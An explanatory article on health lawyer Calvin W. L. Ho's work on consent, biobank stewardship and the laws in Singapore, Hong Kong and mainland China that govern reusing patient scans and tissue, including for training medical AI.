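# Calvin W. L. Ho on health data governance, consent and data sharing in Asia

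## Who Calvin Ho is and what problem he works on

Calvin Wai-Loon Ho is a health lawyer and bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. He studies the terms on which researchers and companies may reuse patient records and tissue left over from surgery. Medical AI systems, for example, learn from patient records that hospitals mostly made to treat people. Much of Ho's work concerns Singapore and Hong Kong, where he held university posts before moving to Monash.

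Suppose a hospital has stored ten years of chest scans. Doctors ordered each scan to diagnose one patient, but a research team now wants to use the whole archive to train a model that detects early lung cancer. This is a secondary use of the scans, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one the hospital collected them for.

*Governance of automated image analysis and artificial intelligence analytics in healthcare* (2019), by Ho, Soon and colleagues, explains that developers need large, machine-readable datasets that represent the range of patients and diseases and record where the data came from. A few hundred scans are not enough. For most such models, someone must also label what is normal and abnormal in the images, which is slow. The images used to validate a model should ideally not overlap with those used to test it, so developers need even more of them. Hospitals also differ in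 their machines, imaging protocols and patients, so a model that works well on one archive may do badly on the next. The team will therefore want scans from other hospitals too, and a project that began by reusing one hospital's data will then involve sharing data between institutions, perhaps across a border.

The team cannot ask every patient for consent, because some have moved, some have died, and many came to the hospital once and never returned. Even an expensive search would leave the team with only the scans of people who were easy to find and willing to answer. Those people may differ from the rest in age, health or trust in doctors, so their scans are a poor basis for a model meant to work on everyone. In June 2023 a story in Singapore's *Straits Times*, which also ran in The Star as *Paper raises ethical issues on use of AI and big data* (2023), raised the question of what happens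 when researchers cannot feasibly get a person's consent for the specific use of their data in an AI study.

### Consent, de-identification and review

Specific consent is agreement to one described study or use. For the lung model, the form would name the research team, the disease and what the team will do with the scans. If the team later wanted to look for heart disease in the same images, it would have to ask for consent again.

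Broad consent means asking patients less often. On admission, a patient might agree that the hospital may use her scans in a range of future research, under oversight that the form describes. That one signature could cover the lung study, a heart study five years later and projects nobody has thought of yet. She gives up the chance to judge each project herself, so much depends on whoever judges them for her.

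Singapore's Human Biomedical Research Act 2015 generally requires "appropriate consent" before researchers use human tissue. According to *Your Tumour Can Save Lives*, a 2025 article on the country's consent procedures, researchers must tell the donor the specific purpose of the research if they know it, and the general purpose if they do not. On the article's interpretation, broad consent is therefore the minimum the Act accepts, and the same standard appears to apply whether surgeons removed the tissue for research or for treatment.

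Neither form of consent helps much with scans already in the archive if nobody mentioned research to the patients at the time. One response is de-identification, in which the hospital removes identifying details such as the name, date of birth and record number from the image and its accompanying file. Re-identification may still be possible. A head scan, for example, shows the shape of the face, and a rare disease together with a postcode may be enough to identify someone. Removing more detail lowers that risk but also makes the data less useful to developers, who want full descriptions of where each image came from and whom it shows. Data protection law does not apply to health information once it has been sufficiently anonymised, as Ho and colleagues noted, so de-identifying a scan to protect the patient may also remove her legal say over its use.

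The other response is review by an ethics board (often called an institutional review board), a committee that examines a research proposal before work starts. It weighs the risks to participants against the value of the study and checks how the researchers will seek consent. In many systems it may also let a study go ahead without consent. *Automated analysis of limited echocardiograms*, a 2022 study of heart ultrasound images from patients with COVID-19, is a real case similar to the imaginary hospital. Staff at seven American sites obtained local approval and collected the data. The researchers found that software could analyse the images in most practical respects and that its measurements were associated with how patients fared. The Mayo Clinic's review board approved the study, and neither national law nor the institution's rules required patients' written consent. Such an approval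 establishes that the use was permissible, but nobody had to find out whether the patients would have agreed.

Tissue raises much the same questions. A biobank is an organised store of human tissue and linked data kept for research, and much of the tissue may be residual, meaning left over from surgery or diagnosis. Singapore's experience suggests that research there relies heavily on hospitals for such material. According to the 2016 article *Has the biobank bubble burst?*, a national tissue bank was founded with public money in 2002 and later became the Singapore Bio-bank. It closed in September 2011 because few researchers used it and its finances looked unsustainable. Collections of various kinds in the country went on to thrive. Repositories at two large hospital groups, SingHealth and the National University Health System, collected mainly residual samples from patients, so secondary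 use was a routine part of their work.

Tissue and scans differ in ways that matter for consent. Researchers use up a tissue sample, but they can copy a scan without limit. If a donor withdraws consent, a hospital can destroy her stored sample, but it cannot easily remove a scan from a model already trained on it. Tissue also contains DNA, which carries information about the donor's relatives, who have not consented.

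### From Singapore to Hong Kong and Monash

Ho read law at Cambridge, practised in London and Singapore, served as an assistant director of Singapore's Legal Aid Bureau and took a doctorate in law at Cornell, according to Monash University. He then worked as an assistant professor at the Centre for Biomedical Ethics in the National University of Singapore's medical school. From 2014 to 2019 he was also co-head of the World Health Organization's Collaborating Centre for Bioethics in Singapore, according to *Calvin Wai-Loon Ho*, a profile from CERCLE, a coalition for equitable research in low-resource settings.

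He was an associate professor of law at the University of Hong Kong and co-director of its Centre for Medical Ethics and Law, which the law and medical faculties run together. He is now an associate professor at Monash Law School and remains a research fellow of the Hong Kong centre. He has kept his interest in tissue since the move, and in July 2025 he and two colleagues, Marc Trabsky and Karinne Ludlow, made a submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission's review of human tissue laws.

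Since 2016, Ho has been a member of the regulatory and ethics group of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that develops common standards for sharing genomic data. According to a Broad Institute speaker biography, he also formerly co-headed the Alliance's task team on accountability policy. The Centre for Medical Ethics and Law lists him as principal investigator on a related grant for a project on data sharing in large-scale sequencing.

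The other post is on the Ethics Advisory Committee of the Hong Kong Genome Institute, which he joined in 2021. The Hong Kong government set up and owns the institute. Its main work is the Hong Kong Genome Project, which sequences the whole genomes of patients with undiagnosed diseases, hereditary cancers and other conditions to help diagnose them and to build a genome database of the local population. The institute's *2024-25 Annual Report* (2025) puts recruitment at more than 50,000 people, through 12 public hospitals. The project's planners could discuss research with patients from the start, which the hospital with the old scans cannot do.

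Consent has still taken continuing work. Ho's committee reviews and approves the project's ethics protocol and advises on how staff should seek patients' consent. It met twice between April 2024 and June 2025, and its business included people who withdrew and then enrolled again, children who co-signed their consent forms, and the need to ask those children afresh once they reached adulthood. Members also discussed the ethics of sequencing newborn babies and of using AI in genomic medicine. The review boards of the partner hospitals approved the project before recruitment began in July 2021 and receive a progress report each year. A separate Data Advisory Committee approves the rules for access to the data and for their transfer. The Hong Kong Genome Institute thus divides between committees what a consent form tends to run together, namely whether a person has agreed to take part and who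 may later see the data. (The annual report lists the committee's topics and does not attribute views to members, so it is a guide to the questions in front of Ho and no guide to his answers.)

### From genetic privacy to medical AI

Ho and Terry Kaan, then a colleague at the National University of Singapore, edited an earlier book, *Genetic privacy* (Kaan and Ho, 2013), that also dealt with relatives who had not signed anything. Its contributors held different views of what privacy is and how far law can protect it. One familiar view is that privacy means individual control, so people may release or withhold information about themselves. Consent fits this view because a person who controls information can sign it away.

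The book's abstract describes privacy as "an unwieldy concept" that has escaped definition, and it adds several considerations that individual control leaves out. One is the interest of people who share a genetic inheritance. If a woman learns that she carries a variant that raises the risk of cancer, she also learns something about her sister, so her consent to a study doesn't cover everyone it affects. Another is social context. A patient expects a radiologist to read her chest scan but may object if an insurer sees it. The abstract also treats privacy as freedom from illegitimate and excessive surveillance, which concerns the power of whoever gathers the records as well as how sensitive each record is.

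The editors, Ho and Kaan, wrote the opening chapter, *The notion of genetic privacy* (2013). Ho alone wrote another chapter, "Navigating the Privacy Complex of Self, Other, and Relationality", which follows one by the philosopher Onora O'Neill on whether data protection can secure personal privacy. The wider idea of privacy comes from the collection as a whole, and its editors do not necessarily hold every view in it.

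If relatives have a stake in a person's genetic data, somebody has to decide how much weight to give it, and a brother's objection could in principle block a study that his sister wants to join. Individual control gives a clear but incomplete answer to who decides, which leaves some decisions to ethics boards and the holders of the data.

Another conclusion in the abstract is that genetic information may be significant, but "not exceptionally so". If that is right, rules developed for genes and tissue have some bearing on scans and hospital records, and there is less reason to build a separate ethics for each. That assumption also makes it easier to see Ho's later subjects as one line of work.

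In 2017 he wrote about tissue in a study of a Singapore hospital's consent forms. From 2019 he wrote regularly about AI and large health datasets, beginning with an article on medical images that he wrote with the neurologist Derek Soon, the geographer Karel Caals and the radiologist Jeevesh Kapur.

That article gives a reason for confidentiality that goes beyond the individual patient. Patients speak openly to doctors they trust to keep a secret, and everyone benefits when they do. So the hospital with the scans is weighing the public's interest in confidentiality, as well as one patient's privacy, against the public's interest in better diagnosis. If patients came to think that whatever they told a doctor would end up with a software company, some would say less, and both their care and the data would suffer.

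Ho and colleagues proposed what they called a new social contract on the use of information. Professional bodies such as colleges of radiologists would bring together policymakers, other interested groups and the public to decide how much control society should have over personal information, how far it may serve the public interest, what safeguards are needed, and how to share the benefits. For the chest scans, they would agree in advance whether a company may train on them and what the hospital's patients get in return. The article lists the parties and the agenda but leaves the terms open. It also has radiologists broker the agreement, although they have a stake in the result because they would use the software and, on some predictions, lose work to it. Ho and colleagues respond that doctors have the necessary expertise and public duties, which is a fair reason to include them but a weaker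 reason to have them lead.

Ho has since written about these questions for government advisers and in relation to other legal systems. *Human biomedical research in the age of 'big data' analytics* (2021) is his opening chapter in a volume from Singapore's Bioethics Advisory Committee. The Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *AI & Digital Health* page lists a 2024 paper he co-authored on trust and the European Union's AI Act. His publications of 2025 and 2026 include an article on governing medical AI in the Greater Bay Area, which comprises Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in Guangdong, and a chapter on digital measures against epidemics in Hong Kong.

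Ho's account of the problem has three parts: consent, legal permission and trustworthy institutions. For the hospital with the scans, consent depends on what its patients agreed to, how the agreement was worded, and whether that wording covers a project nobody mentioned to them. Legal permission comes from the statutes that let the hospital use the scans with or without that agreement. The institutions are the review boards, data holders and professional bodies that have to deserve patients' confidence once patients no longer decide each use themselves.

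## What a Singapore hospital's consent forms showed

Chan and Ho (2017), in *A Ten-Year Retrospective Analysis of Consent*, reviewed consent forms from 2002 to 2011 to see how patients at one Singapore hospital had answered when staff asked for their leftover tissue. They concluded that willingness to donate depended less on how rigorously staff sought consent than on patients' sense that the system would not harm them. The detailed figures come from Chan (2015), *Research Ethics and Consent on the Collection and Use of Human Biological Materials*, a doctoral thesis that Ho co-supervised. The thesis combines a review of 18 earlier studies, a count of the hospital's forms and interviews with 100 patients.

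### A few lines on a surgical form

At National University Hospital, the form on which patients consented to surgery also had a short paragraph about leftover tissue. Patients crossed out either "agree" or "do not agree" to say whether the hospital could use the tissue for research, education and study. In that paragraph, the hospital promised that surgeons would take no extra tissue, but it did not mention medical records or a right to withdraw. If a patient refused, the hospital destroyed the tissue as waste and recorded the refusal so that nobody would ask again.

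The hospital's repository had room and use for only about a tenth of the tissue from patients who agreed. A pathologist went through each day's list of operations to pick out promising samples, mainly cancers, and a nurse then asked the patients they came from for a second, fuller consent. The nurse explained that companies might gain access to the tissue, that patients would not receive research results and that they could withdraw later. This second consent also covered medical information, which the repository linked to the sample by a code.

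Both procedures were for broad consent, since neither named a particular study. The hospital never offered these patients specific consent, so its records cannot show whether they would have preferred it.

Chan counted 167,329 surgical forms, of which 73.58% recorded agreement. Blank forms counted as refusals, because the hospital would not have kept the tissue. This method makes sense for estimating how much tissue a repository can use, but it is a poor measure of what patients wanted, and the tables do not separate blank forms from actual refusals.

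A Dutch experiment suggests how much this can matter. In *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures*, Rebers, Vermeulen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 1,319 patients at six hospitals to different procedures. Of the 440 who had to return a signed form before researchers could use their tissue, 172 never sent it back and only one refused. When patients had to act only if they objected, researchers could use almost every sample. The effect in Singapore was probably smaller, because the Dutch patients had to post their forms and so had more chance to forget than someone with the form already in hand.

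### Who agreed

Chan and Ho suggest that gender, religious belief and socioeconomic status could indicate how willing a patient is to donate. The thesis gives these rates, among others:

| Group | Forms | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 167,329 | 73.58% |
| Men | 71,916 | 78.00% |
| Women | 95,409 | 70.24% |
| Private patients | 58,411 | 75.98% |
| Subsidised patients | 108,835 | 72.30% |
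| Forms from 2002 | 10,717 | 61.89% |
| Forms from 2008 | 18,674 | 83.15% |
| Forms from 2011 | 19,101 | 71.66% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 27,686 | 61.64% |
| Urology | 6,303 | 88.50% |
| Diagnostic imaging | 6,118 | 32.77% |

Chan compares men and women with an odds ratio. The odds of agreement are the number of forms that recorded it divided by the number that did not, so the ratio is

(56,097 / 15,819) ÷ (67,020 / 28,389) = 3.55 ÷ 2.36 = 1.50.

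Men agreed 78.00% of the time and women 70.24%, so men's rate was about a ninth higher. Men's odds of agreeing were one and a half times women's, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so many forms even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

The gap between men and women may also be due less to sex than to the kinds of operation they have. In obstetrics and gynaecology, patients agreed on 17,066 of 27,686 forms. If all of these forms came from women, then women in other departments agreed on 49,954 of 67,723 forms (73.8%), and the gap with men falls from 7.8 percentage points to 4.2. This is our calculation from the thesis's totals, not Chan's. Patients may feel differently about a placenta, or tissue from a miscarriage, than about a gallbladder full of gallstones. Staff in that department may also have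 asked differently or left more forms blank. Chan calls for more research on why departments differed so much.

Chan could not settle the question because the hospital supplied only monthly totals, withholding individual records to protect confidentiality. Without those records, Chan could not compare men and women of the same age who had the same surgery, and acknowledges that a true multivariate analysis was impossible. Chan still combined the separate tables to describe the likeliest donor as a Chinese Buddhist man in his sixties in a private ward, and the least likely as an Indian Hindu woman in her thirties in a subsidised one. Separate totals can't support these profiles. Women in their thirties are often in hospital to have a baby, so the same obstetric forms may have lowered the figures both for women and for that age group. The comparison by religion is also less reliable because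 the hospital recorded the religion of nearly half the patients as "Others".

The changes over time were larger than the gap between men and women. Agreement rose by 21 points in six years and then fell by more than 11 in three. The hospital's mix of patients is unlikely to have changed that quickly. Public confidence may have shifted, but staff may also have changed how they asked the question or how carefully they completed the forms. The hospital first compiled the figures to check that staff were handling consent properly. An effort to fill in blank answers would have raised the recorded rate even if patients' views had stayed the same.

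### From consent to stewardship

Chan and Ho use the forms for an argument about governance, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Patients in general did not decide on the basis of the details that staff gave them.
2. Those who donated had backgrounds that made them feel secure, or confident that no harm would come to them.
3. That feeling came from the trustworthiness of the system more than from the rigour of consent-taking.
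4. Biobanks must therefore earn and keep that confidence through good stewardship, and rigorous consent-taking is not enough.

Stewardship here means looking after donors' interests and directing the use of their tissue towards the common good. Chan contrasts a steward with a custodian, who only keeps the samples safe and controls access to them. A steward must also decide whether a proposed use serves the purpose for which people gave the tissue, and answer for that decision.

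The thesis proposes several ways to put this into practice. An ethics committee would review each project and a separate committee would allocate the tissue. Researchers would sign agreements on how they may use it. A trusted third party would hold the code that links samples to names. Donors would keep the right to withdraw, and the biobank would tell them through a website or bulletins what researchers were doing with their tissue. Chan also wants a statutory regulator, arguing that institutions should not be the only judges of their own conduct.

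One reason to put these duties on the institution is that researchers know leftover tissue may be valuable, while patients tend to regard it as rubbish. A longer form does little to inform a patient who is about to have surgery and doesn't read it. Chan also argues that asking donors again before every new study would disregard the trust they had already shown. This is less convincing, because a person can trust a hospital and still want to be asked.

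The thesis and the article differ slightly on consent. Chan defends the claim that specific consent is "neither morally meaningful nor important" to people who give residual tissue. Ho put it more mildly in an April 2017 talk on the research. His slides for *A Call for a More Holistic Approach to Governance of Biobanks* (Ho, 2017) describe specific consent as having no special moral significance beyond expressing respect for persons. That is a large exception, since respect for persons is one of the main reasons for asking for consent at all. The joint article also describes Singapore's new statutory list of information for donors as welcome and important for keeping donation informed and voluntary.

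Even the thesis retains consent. Chan rejects presumed consent unless legislation or public endorsement supports it, and would let donors withdraw if researchers took up work that offended their values, such as cloning. The dispute is therefore over how much donors need to know and how often a biobank should ask them for consent.

### What the interviews can support

The forms record what patients chose but not why. Chan relied on interviews with 100 patients in 2011 and 2012 for their reasons, and these give good support to the claim that details mattered little. Seventy-four were content with the brief form, while 26 wanted more information. Some said they had been too tired or worried to read, and others had already made up their minds. One patient said "whatever is written in the form does not affect my decision".

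Chan sorted the patients' reasons for donating and counted trust in research and researchers 54 times, benefit to others 38 times and having no use for the tissue 28 times. Elsewhere the thesis gives altruism as the main reason for 92% of patients, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. All 100 would let researchers at the hospital or university use their tissue, but 31 objected to commercial laboratories and drug companies using it, so patients who ignored the details of a form could still care who received their tissue.

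However, all the interviewees had donated to the repository or meant to, and 82 had donated before. Chan also invited patients who had refused on the surgical form, but they declined to be interviewed. The sample therefore cannot show whether donors trusted the hospital more than refusers did.

The setting may also have favoured expressions of trust. The interviews were in English, which excluded patients who were not comfortable in that language. Chan and the repository's own consent nurses conducted them together on the hospital's wards after surgery. A patient still in the nurses' care has a reason not to say that she distrusts the institution or felt pressed to agree. Only one response mentioned a dependent relationship as a reason for donating, but that is weak evidence that dependence was rare.

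Habit could also explain some of the agreement, since someone who has donated before may do so again without much thought. Someone signing a stack of papers before an operation may defer to what the hospital seems to want. Patients also lose very little by giving away tissue that a surgeon has to remove anyway. Chan cites an earlier survey of 548 Singaporean adults in which only 49.3% were willing to give blood for genetic research, and many respondents were afraid of pain and needles. The two studies covered different people and different questions, but the contrast suggests that convenience accounts for part of the hospital's high rate.

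The evidence that donors felt secure is also weaker than it first appears. The thesis reports that, of the 100, 41 said donation carried no risk and 40 were unsure. Being unsure of a risk does not imply confidence that the hospital has dealt with it. Most patients could not describe the safeguards on their tissue, and Chan questions whether their trust was informed or "blind faith".

Chan argues that the governance of tissue research in Singapore lacked transparency and accountability in those years, and that the government had not yet set up the regulator its advisers recommended. Yet nearly three-quarters of the forms recorded agreement. If Chan is right about the safeguards, the system did not fully deserve patients' trust, which weakens the claim that their confidence came from its trustworthiness. Their trust may have come from good experiences with their own doctors, or from the reputation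 of a public hospital.

The case for stewardship survives this objection and is in one way stronger for it. Patients who agree without reading the form or knowing the safeguards have little protection unless the institution behaves well. But this argument rests on patients' vulnerability, and a high rate of agreement does not show that the institution deserves their confidence. The argument is also compatible with improving both consent and governance.

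Patients' satisfaction with a short form should also be interpreted cautiously. In the Dutch trial, Rebers and colleagues found that people tended to prefer the procedure they had just been through. Among those who had gone through informed consent, 64% preferred it, compared with 43% of those who had received information and a chance to opt out. About 70% of patients in each of these groups felt well informed, compared with 31% of those who could opt out but received no active explanation. The Singapore patients may have approved of the short form partly because they were familiar with it.

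*Better governance starts with better words*, a 2022 article on tissue research, agrees with Chan and Ho that consent depends on sound governance. But it draws a more demanding conclusion from studies in which tissue donors wanted a continuing say, including more insight into how researchers used their tissue and a voice in how they learned of the results. On that view, a steward has to involve donors over time, and a bulletin about what has already happened may not be enough.

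### What a thousand Singaporeans weighed

Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues later surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 citizens and permanent residents in their homes for *Trust and Trade-Offs in Sharing Data for Precision Medicine* (2021). Precision medicine uses genetic and other data to fit care more closely to each patient. Of those surveyed, 64% were willing to share de-identified health data for research approved by an ethics board without consenting again to each study. Of the 36% who were unwilling, 60% wanted control at all times and 35% distrusted the research process and its protections.

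The survey also tested how people trade one consideration against another. Respondents repeatedly chose among three imaginary arrangements, each combining a user of the data, a purpose, a level of sensitivity and a form of consent. In this method, called conjoint analysis, software uses the choices to estimate a score for every option, such as "hospital" or "private insurer". The sum of an arrangement's four scores predicts how attractive people will find it.

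The weight of a consideration normally comes from the distance between its best and worst options:

weight = distance for that consideration ÷ sum of the distances for all four.

For example, if changing the user from a government agency to an insurer lowers an arrangement's score by 40 points, and the differences for all four factors add up to 100, the user has a weight of 40%. In the survey, the weights were 39.5% for who used the data, 28.5% for the purpose, 19.5% for the sensitivity of the data and 12.6% for consent.

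These weights give some independent support to Chan and Ho's view that people look first at the institution. Changing who would use the data affected people's choices about three times as much as changing the form of consent. Depending on the other terms, 76% to 88% would accept a government agency using de-identified data for health research, compared with 31% to 49% for drug and biotechnology companies and 14% to 27% for insurers. Lysaght and colleagues warn against attributing the low weight of consent to Asian culture. They suggest that earlier studies may have made consent look more important by asking about it without the other considerations.

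However, the weights depend on the options that the researchers offered. The users ranged widely, from government agencies to private insurers. The forms of consent were consent for every study, consent for some studies and one-time consent for all studies. The survey didn't include an option with no consent at all. If it had, the gap between the best and worst forms of consent might have been much larger, and so might the weight of consent. The 12.6% therefore measures how much people cared about the kind of consent, given that they would be asked at least once.

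Consent made a difference even within that narrow range, since respondents found one-time consent significantly less acceptable than the alternatives. The weights are also averages, and about a fifth of the whole sample insisted on control at all times. An average can't show whether it would be fair to override those people. It also can't show how trustworthy the favoured institutions are, because respondents rated them by reputation, much as the hospital's patients seem to have done.

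The survey found no significant differences by gender, ethnicity or religion, but a sample of 1,000 could easily miss a four-point gap between men and women. Older patients were more willing to donate tissue, while younger survey respondents were more willing to share data with universities, drug companies and insurers. Tissue and data may raise different worries, so agreeing to give one may not predict agreeing to give the other.

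Other researchers have nonetheless used both sets of figures to argue for weaker consent requirements. *Your Tumour Can Save Lives* cites the hospital's 73.58% and the survey as signs that Singaporeans might accept research on de-identified tissue without consent, and offers an opt-out scheme as a milder alternative. (It gives the survey's figure as 67%, but that is the share of willing respondents who thought the benefits of research outweighed the risks.) It acknowledges that the hospital data are older than the Human Biomedical Research Act and that specific studies of public opinion are still needed. Its proposal goes well beyond what Chan and Ho concluded. The hospital had asked its patients for consent, and 44,209 of the forms did not record agreement. If consent were not required, researchers could also use tissue from the patients who had not agreed, including those who had crossed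 out "agree".

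## When the law allows health data to be used, with or without consent

A hospital needs legal permission to reuse records without asking its patients, and the conditions vary by jurisdiction. In Singapore, a team that wants old chest scans for its lung cancer model would need either a review board's waiver of consent or scans that no longer identify anyone. In Hong Kong, a research exemption might be enough. A hospital in Shenzhen would by default need separate consent, and would also need a legal mechanism for sending the scans to Hong Kong.

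### Singapore: two Acts that stop at identifiable data

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA) covers private organisations, including the companies that run the public hospitals, but not government agencies. It applies to data about a person whom the organisation can identify, either from the data alone or with other information it is likely to have. Consent is the default, with a list of exceptions. Under the research exception, a hospital may use identifiable scans without consent on four conditions:

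- the research cannot reasonably be done without identifiable data;
- the use has a clear public benefit;
- nobody will use the results to make a decision that affects the individual patient;
- any published results do not identify the patient.

The hospital may disclose the scans to an outside team only if seeking consent is also impracticable. The Act therefore sets fewer conditions for a hospital that trains its own model than for one that gives the archive to a university or a company. The third condition is hard to apply to medical AI, because doctors may later use the finished model on the patients whose scans were used to train it.

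The Human Biomedical Research Act 2015 (HBRA) is narrower and stricter, and it prevails where the two Acts conflict. It covers research into the prevention, diagnosis or treatment of disease that uses identifiable health information, so it applies to the lung project as long as the scans carry names. It requires appropriate consent, which must be given in writing and, by default, in front of a witness. Researchers must first explain the purpose, the foreseeable risks, the right to withdraw and how they will protect confidentiality. This procedure suits people who are joining a study but is of little use for someone who had one scan eight years ago.

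A review board may waive consent if it is satisfied that the team needs identifiable data, that the risk to patients is minimal and that the waiver will not harm their rights or welfare. The research must also contribute to the greater public good, and getting consent must be impracticable or take disproportionate effort. The lung team could probably meet most of these conditions, but it might struggle to explain why its model needs patients' names. Its best argument is that linking a scan from 2016 to a cancer diagnosis from 2021 requires knowing the patient's identity. The names can be removed once the records are linked, so a careful board might waive consent for the linking alone.

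If hospital staff remove the identifying details before the team receives the data, the team may not need a waiver. The Singapore Medical Association's *Changing Clinical Research Landscape in Singapore and the Impact of HBRA* describes consent and de-identification as alternative ways to protect participants whose data researchers reuse. When the data are de-identified, neither Act requires a board to consider whether the project serves the public good, although a hospital's own policy may. Since 2021 the PDPA has made it an offence to re-identify anonymised data without authority, which deters snooping but gives patients no say over uses that leave them anonymous. The HBRA is stricter about tissue and generally requires consent even if researchers never learn the donor's name, so a patient who objects to research can keep her tumour out of a study more easily than her scan.

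This comparison comes from the two statutes, not from Ho, though it fits the point he and his colleagues made in 2019 about anonymised data. The social contract they proposed would help fill the gap, because its terms could cover both anonymised and named scans. It would depend on professional bodies and hospitals keeping to it, since neither Act enforces it.

The Health Information Bill, which Parliament passed on 12 January 2026, will put many more scans in one place. According to gov.sg's *What is the Health Information Bill?* (2026), every licensed healthcare provider will have to send key information to the National Electronic Health Record, including diagnoses, test results and radiological images. The government says the aim is to coordinate care better. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the health ministry intends the law to take effect from early 2027 and has ruled out any access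 to the record for insurance purposes. A duty to send a scan to the national record does not give a developer permission to train on it, so the lung team would still have to satisfy the two older Acts. But keeping the scans in a single national record makes secondary use more tempting, and the rules on who may use them will matter more.

Review boards also take guidance from the Bioethics Advisory Committee, which advises the Singapore government. Its essay collection *The Future of Bioethics in Singapore* (2021), written for researchers, board members and the public, opens with Ho's chapter on big data and AI. The committee then moved to formal advice with a consultation paper, *Ethical, Legal and Social Issues Arising from Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), prepared by a review group chaired by the geneticist Patrick Tan and the surgeon Ngiam Kee Yuan. In the accompanying list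 of questions, the committee defined responsible use as fair and transparent use that does not compromise the integrity of the data, and asked how researchers could avoid discrimination against participants and bias in the research.

The committee released its final report on 21 February 2025, after considering the responses. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bioethics Advisory Committee releases report on ethical use of big data* (2025), the report covers ethical, legal and social issues and is meant to guide researchers, health professionals and review boards. It is advice and does not amend either Act. It is most likely to affect matters that the HBRA leaves to judgement, such as what counts as minimal risk or the greater public good. The report is the committee's work and not a statement of Ho's position.

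### Hong Kong: a broad exemption for research

Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (PDPO) applies to both government and private bodies. Its six data protection principles cover collection, accuracy and retention, use, security, openness, and people's access to their own data. A hospital does not generally need consent to collect data, but it must collect only what it needs, by fair means, and tell patients what the data are for.

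Under the third principle, which covers use, an organisation needs a person's "prescribed consent" to use their personal data for a new purpose. This means express and voluntary consent that the person has not withdrawn in writing. A purpose is new if it is neither the original purpose nor directly related to it. Training a commercial model on the chest scans looks like a new purpose.

Section 62 of the Ordinance lifts that restriction for statistics and research. Its only conditions are that the organisation uses the data for no other purpose and that the results don't identify anyone. It does not require a review board, a public benefit or any sign that consent would be hard to get. Hospitals usually send research to an ethics committee anyway, under their own rules. Because the Ordinance protects only living people, it doesn't cover the scans of patients who have died.

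The lung team would therefore have an easier time in Hong Kong than in Singapore, at least until its model became a commercial product. A university group that trains a model and publishes its accuracy is clearly doing research. If a company then sells the same model, a patient could argue that the company used her scan for product development, which is a different purpose. The company could reply that training was research and that the product contains no scans. Section 62 does not define research, so it does not make clear when research becomes product development.

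Hong Kong has no dedicated AI regulation, as HSF Kramer note, and organisations work under existing laws and guidance from several regulators. The privacy commissioner published a model framework for personal data and AI in 2024. The health department also runs a voluntary listing scheme for medical devices. In the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *Medical AI Conference Report*, published in May 2025, Tommy Lam, an engineer at the department, explains that assessors check whether the training data represent patients by race, age and gender. This check also gives developers a regulatory reason to want the whole archive, not only the scans of patients who can be reached.

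Ho's own paper in that collection is about fertility treatment, but it shows how he thinks about regulation in Hong Kong. He argues that the law there focuses on giving patients enough information to choose, and that this has been inadequate for new reproductive technologies. His main example is a trial of AI for choosing embryos to implant. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% when an algorithm chose and 48.2% when embryologists did, and the trial could not show that the algorithm was at least as good. The algorithm saved laboratory time but needed much more expensive equipment. Even if a clinic disclosed all of this accurately, it could still sell anxious patients something of little value.

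Ho proposes a regulatory system that produces evidence. He points to prenatal DNA tests in mainland China, where regulators suspended testing in 2014 because of uneven quality and unsupported claims, then allowed a small number of tests back under conditions. For AI, he wants regulation that lets people take part in the systems that supply data and devices, that supports ethics oversight, and that includes continued checks on how a tool performs after doctors adopt it.

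This argument applies only partly to the scans. A fertility patient gets a treatment and needs to know if it works, but a patient whose scans are in the archive gets nothing directly and may object even to a model that works perfectly. Better evidence about the model wouldn't resolve that objection, though it would help someone judge whether the public benefit is real. Section 62 doesn't require anyone to make that judgment.

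### Mainland China and the Greater Bay Area

The mainland's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classes medical and health information as sensitive. An organisation may handle it only for a specific purpose, when sufficiently necessary, and under strict protection. If the organisation relies on consent, that consent must be separate, so a patient must agree to this particular handling, and signing a general admission form is not enough. The law lists other grounds, including statutory duties and public health emergencies, but it has no general exemption for research. Of the three legal systems, the mainland's gives the lung team the least room to use identifiable scans without consent.

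As in Singapore, the law does not cover anonymised information, but information counts as anonymised only if nobody can identify the person or restore the data. Scans are still personal information if names have only been replaced with codes. National rules issued in 2023 exempt some low-risk research on anonymised data from ethics review, but not research that involves sensitive personal information or commercial interests.

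Tian and Ning (2026), in *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China*, find China's rules fragmented and poorly targeted. They point out that in medical AI, several organisations process data continuously for purposes that are uncertain at the start. Separate consent assumes that someone can state the purpose when the patient signs, but a developer who doesn't yet know how the archive will be useful can't honestly do so.

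Moving the scans is a separate problem because Hong Kong counts as outside the mainland for data transfers. Under national rules from March 2024, an organisation that exports the sensitive information of more than 10,000 people in a year must normally pass a government security assessment. A large hospital's archive would easily exceed that number.

The Greater Bay Area has a simpler route. On 13 December 2023, according to Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office (2024), the city's innovation bureau and the mainland's internet regulator announced a standard contract for moving personal information between Hong Kong and the nine Guangdong cities. Health care was among the first sectors to use it, and the two governments opened it to all sectors in November 2024. The contract is voluntary. In outline it works like this for a Shenzhen hospital and a Hong Kong university:

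1. The hospital makes sure it has a lawful basis under mainland law, which for the scans normally means separate consent.
2. It assesses the effect of the transfer on patients.
3. Both sides sign the standard terms and file the contract with their authorities.
4. The university uses the scans for the agreed purpose and does not pass them to anyone outside the area.

The contract does not limit how many people's data can be transferred, but it excludes anything the authorities have classed as "important data", which might come to include a large health dataset. It changes only the rules for transferring the scans, so the hospital cannot use it to avoid asking patients. The Hong Kong research exemption does not help either, because the data start under mainland law. The contract's last term would prevent a research partner in Singapore or Melbourne from receiving the scans. It is less clear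 whether the partner could receive a model trained on them.

In May 2026 Hong Kong's deputy justice secretary, Cheung Kwok-kwan, told legislators that differing data rules within the Greater Bay Area were a major obstacle to building an AI model for legal services there, according to MLex's *Hong Kong flags cross-border data hurdles for Greater Bay Area* (2026). A medical model would face the same differences, with more sensitive data. For partners further away, the Atlantic Council (2026) finds that access to mainland health data remains "highly managed and case-specific". It argues that China's AI ambitions are pushing it to pool health data at home while tightening control over foreign access.

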